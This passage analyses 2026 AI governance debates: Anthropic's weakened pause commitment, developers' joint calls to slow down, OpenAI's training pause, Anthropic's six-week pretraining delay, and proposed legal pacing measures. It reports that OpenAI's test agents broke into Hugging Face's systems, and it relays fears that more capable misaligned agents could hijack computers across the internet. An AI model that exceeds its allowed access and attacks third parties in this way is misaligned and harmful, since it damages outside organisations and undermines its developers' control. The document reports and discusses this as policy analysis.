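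Version 3.4 also reduced the number of people who must see the full Risk Reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. The others receive a version with minimal redactions.

Anthropic now writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing even outside the situations it lists. In November 2026 it delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to improve security, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

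### Honesty and broken promises

Williams and Freund assessed the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, though the views are their own. Their first reaction was rather negative, because they thought that dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have alarmed people in a way that a report won't, even if Anthropic admits in it that the danger is too high.

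Williams and Freund became more positive after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the commitment, paused, and fallen behind. It could have used the commitment's escape clause, which would have encouraged it to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could admit that it would not pause alone and offer more transparency instead. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely.

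But they also think Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on anyone else, such as guaranteeing a minimum number of staff for the roadmap's goals or requiring the board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability. They argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should push for it harder than it has. They also worry that other companies will follow Anthropic's example and weaken their own policies, but without adding any transparency. Eleven had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and laws in California, New York and the European Union drew on them.

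One critic, commenting under Karnofsky's post, objects more to how Anthropic's staff had described the old policy than to the new one. He writes that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, often to reassure him when he complained that the company was pushing AI capabilities forward. He had argued that Anthropic could never protect its models from state hackers in time and would change the requirement instead. He says staff dismissed this and told him to defer to the company's security experts. He considers the change a "meaningful breaking of a promise".

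Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get the impression that the commitment was binding, and that Anthropic is responsible for this. He replies that companies learn from their first attempts, and that people should judge a revision by whether it improves safety. This argument is reasonable for a test procedure or a reporting schedule but weaker for a promise to stop, because such a promise is valuable mainly if the company keeps it after changing its mind about what it would lose by stopping.

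### Whether Anthropic overlooked competition

The 2023 policy dealt with Anthropic's rivals in a footnote, in the emergency exception and in expressing Anthropic's hope that they would copy it, so it is poor evidence that Anthropic forgot about them. But Anthropic expected governments to bring competition under control before it mattered, whereas version 3.0 treats competition as part of how harm could come about.

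Karnofsky's claim that the commitment always had an exception for careless competitors is only partly right. The October 2024 footnote included such an exception, but the 2023 text allowed one only in an extreme emergency. Although Anthropic could amend the 2023 policy with its board's approval, the commitment was much less conditional when Anthropic announced it than when it withdrew it.

METR's 2023 warning is closer to what happened, but METR wanted a company in this position to say openly that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic never had to say so, because it dropped its duty to pause before the situation it feared had arisen. Karnofsky thinks saying so would have achieved little. He expects that if Anthropic paused alone while the evidence of danger was still ambiguous, it would look "deluded and over-alarmist" and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff.

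Karnofsky also disagrees with the usual description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would rather that all of them slowed down but continues only because it can't trust the others. He believes that some companies close behind the leaders would simply see a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, better promises between companies would not be enough, and only governments could hold those companies back.

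Anthropic's larger mistake was to expect that tests would show clearly when a model had become dangerous, and that governments would respond. Karnofsky notes that Anthropic wrote the policy when prospects for strict regulation were near their peak, a few months after Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others began to warn publicly of catastrophe.

Many people outside the company shared these hopes. *Have we already lost?*, a series of essays from April 2026, describes a 2024 plan from the safety community that relied on developers keeping commitments like this one. The series says such commitments now seem unlikely to hold. However, this was one group's plan, and other safety researchers had never counted on it. More than a year before version 3.0, Greenblatt predicted that a company would not give up its place at the frontier to wait for a complete safety case. Karnofsky now largely agrees.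 He doesn't believe a policy like Anthropic's will make any frontier company slow down significantly on its own, and he would rather the companies admitted this.

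## Developers' calls to slow down together in 2026

Five months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause alone, 1,171 employees of Anthropic and other frontier developers publicly asked for a way for the companies to slow down together.

### The July statement

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short signed statement, warns that AI may soon automate AI research, which could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the systems they build. It says society may then need more time for security and oversight. But each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", and nobody yet has the tools to slow all the leading developers at once. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

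The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines. Many of the signers work on alignment, including Jan Leike and Chris Olah at Anthropic, Boaz Barak at OpenAI, and Anca Dragan, who manages Rohin Shah at Google DeepMind. Their threat model includes competition, which stops any one company from responding to a danger that all of them can see. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The signatures and Gao's comment are good evidence of what these researchers believe, but they don't show what kind of developer the researchers' technical papers assume.

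John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed because the statement helps to establish "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. This could matter a great deal if Fudenberg and Koh's model is right, since the firms in it may race or hold back depending on what each expects the other to do. But an employee gives up very little by signing, so a rival learns less from a signature than from an actual delay. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved.

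### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI slowed some of its work a few weeks later, after a July accident in which AI agents it was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported for *Time* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened and tested its research environments. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, but smaller runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI was also responding to tests suggesting that its next model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities.

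A leading developer can therefore stop some of its training in a close race. However, OpenAI had a strong reason of its own to stop, because its agents had attacked another company and the public would have blamed it for a second attack. It would have had less reason to stop for a danger that it shared with every other developer.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes of pace were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and he wanted companies to use the extra time to build serious preventative controls, which he thought were still missing.

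### The race to the top

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons in September for slowing down. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. Amodei wrote that this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could hijack computers across the whole internet. He urged every company to act as if the attack had happened to it, and acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

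Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the faults researchers needed to study. He compares pausing then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show those faults, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
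2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying them.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. In reply, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

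Altman's reply is an example of what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice pushes its competitors to match it. In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how this works through recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and when they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

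Amodei bases this on his own experience and gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that recruits can see and that don't slow a company down much. It is harder to apply to a long pause, because many researchers want to work on the most advanced systems. Karnofsky expected Anthropic's rivals to find recruitment easier if Anthropic paused alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also worries that some candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of the practice's importance.

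Amodei concedes "a real tension" in the theory. A leading company can do more to improve other companies' practices, but its lead also makes the whole field move faster. He thinks Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension, but he believes its record supports the strategy overall. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is drawing its competitors into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate. Amodei also admits that a company in second place can still lead by example, though less powerfully, which weakens the case for being first.

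In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself. He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's initial public offering, which went ahead in November. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but Karpf answers that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a fair criticism of the first step on its own, since an evaluator can report a problem but can't stop the company.

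### The six-week delay

In the November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

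Amodei called a six-week pause "very substantial" because the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". He added that these companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the whole passage.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic made other changes at the same time. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, which postponed some launches. It had moved dozens of technical staff from building more capable models to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior researchers. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier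 before using that model to help improve later ones.

The delay stopped only Anthropic's pretraining, and the company's other research continued. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. If the delay had stopped all of Anthropic's progress for six weeks, it would have used up about half of a three-month lead.

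The figure comes from the AI Futures Project's computer model of how AI speeds up AI research. The forecasters modelled a six-week gap in pretraining, with research and development continuing, and estimated how much this would delay dangerous capabilities. A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows how a six-week gap can cause a delay of only a few days. Suppose the new model would make Anthropic's research 6% faster. If it arrives 42 days late, the company loses 6% of 42 days of research, or about two and a half days. Meanwhile, its existing models keep working and its researchers keep finding better methods to use in the delayed run.

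The 14-day wait is shorter but could have a larger effect, because it would apply each time the company improved its models. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. The table combines their results with Lifland's for two earlier milestones.

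| Wait before a new model can help with AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 months or more | 126 days |
| 90 days | About 2 months or more | Up to about 5 months | No estimate |

Lifland gives a single range for waits of 60 to 90 days, so the table's split between the last two rows is approximate. He generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is limited because researchers keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two he hoped for in September.

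These estimates measure only how much later an AI arrives and leave out what Anthropic does with the time. Six weeks of security work by a much larger team could be valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrived on the same day, but nobody has estimated that benefit.

There is also some doubt about how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether it had just finished pretraining a group of models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone at the company would probably expose the delay if it were a cover for racing ahead. Evaluators with access to Anthropic's training schedule could settle the question.

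OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed part of their work though no law required it, so competition doesn't rule out all restraint by a single company. But both kept other research going, and neither delayed long enough to lose its place among the leaders. Both resemble Shlegeris's rushed reasonable developer. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested Anthropic would not stand still while competitors passed it. The day before Amodei announced the delay, according to Constantin, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model's abilities.

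### What Amodei wants from the law

In his second essay, Amodei mainly proposes legislation that would apply to every frontier company in the United States. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. The legislation would also require embedded evaluators, the waiting period, and some way for the government to slow frontier development as a whole.

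For the last of these, Johnson reports that Amodei considered two methods. The government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or it could block the training and use of more capable models until their safeguards improved. Amodei is open to both but prefers the second, because it would give companies a reason to make their technology safer. He suggests that Congress could let a federal standards centre decide when a pause is needed.

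The AI Futures Project prefers limits on computing power. Lifland agrees that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but expects disputes over its decisions because the science of risk assessment is so immature. Anthropic had already run into this problem with its own policy, when it struggled to tell whether its models had crossed a threshold.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a more measurable limit, based on a model's perplexity after pretraining. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in 20 has a perplexity of 20. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity, or beyond limits on other measurements, until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

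Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but find several weaknesses:

- **Gaming:** a company could train a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones.
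- **Stored progress:** companies could go on discovering better training methods without using them. If the limit ended, or one company broke it, AI could then improve very quickly. Someone could also steal the unused methods.
- **Later training:** today's pretrained models may already be good enough for a company to automate AI research by improving only the later stages of training.

They still think the limit would help, because it would set a common standard that companies could later extend. They would prefer one that also restricted research on better training methods.

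A company can't easily arrange such a limit privately with its rivals because competition law restricts agreements to hold back products. A joint slowdown could look like such an agreement even if its purpose was safety. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

The government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026, and Amodei writes that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedding evaluators in companies. Such evaluators could help to verify a slowdown, but admitting them doesn't oblige a company to slow down.

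### Whether the United States can slow down alone

The AI Futures Project's main objection concerns China. Amodei writes that with the right choices, people can make the risks of AI "very small", which Lifland reads as implying that a slowdown within the United States might be enough. Lifland thinks learning to align superintelligence with high confidence would take many years of slower progress. Because America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he concludes that the two countries probably need an agreement.

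He would have American companies pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that they were serious. The government would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, such as the one in *AI 2040*. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, the companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants the benefits of AI and does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He supports talks with China, the third step of his September plan, and welcomes a new hotline through which the two countries can report AI incidents. But he would combine the talks with limits on exports to China.

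The disagreement depends partly on how long alignment will take, and Amodei's own figures are a problem for his position. He hopes for an extra year or two of safety work, but writes that Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. If the United States slowed down for a year or two and China did not, it would probably lose its lead before the work was finished. Amodei's plan therefore depends on export controls and better security to slow Chinese developers too. That could work if they rely heavily on American chips and on copying American models. Otherwise, even if a law restrained every American company, the government would face the same choice with China that Anthropic now faces with OpenAI.

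### Distrust between companies

An agreement also requires companies to believe that their rivals will keep it. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that Anthropic finds this especially hard because it justifies its own work by distrusting everyone else's. He published the letter on 26 November, about three months after leaving the company, where he had worked on reinforcement learning and led a team that built research infrastructure. He updated it on 1 December to account for the training delay.

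Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's leaders and employees are sincere, and that their sincerity is part of the problem. If they think their company is more likely than its competitors to do good, they have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, and can more easily justify giving up a safety principle that might slow it down. He writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on more capable AI, later decided to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He also mentions that Anthropic abandoned its commitment to pause.

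Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has sped up the race because it advanced the frontier itself, Chinese developers trained on its models' answers, and its success put pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI. He also thinks its employees have a motive to keep thinking badly of their competitors, since a more charitable view would make their own work harder to defend. He says he did not see how far this had affected his own reasoning until he left.

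A company's opinion of its rivals can decide whether it races, as a defence of Anthropic in the comments on StanislavKrym's post illustrates. The commenter supposes that things have about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic moves quickly, but only 60% if a competitor does. Stopping alone would then make a good outcome less likely. If Anthropic's withdrawal also slowed the race and added 5 percentage points, the chance would be 65%, and stopping would still be worse than continuing. But if the competitor's chance were 78% to begin with, the total would rise to 83%, and Anthropic would do better to stop. All of these numbers are invented.

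Zarkesh does not measure how much Anthropic sped up the race, and other companies might have advanced nearly as fast without it. Anthropic's distrust may be partly justified, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But Altman agreed to outside evaluators, and OpenAI published its models' pretraining results without any promise that its competitors would do the same. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch", because companies usually guard such information closely.

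He suggests that OpenAI may expect a limit on perplexity to help it compete, and that every company's preferences about regulation will reflect its interests to some degree. Any limit will also have real technical faults, so a company that would lose by it can always cite them as a respectable reason to refuse. If Anthropic accepted a workable limit that put it at a disadvantage to OpenAI, that would be good evidence against Zarkesh's account.
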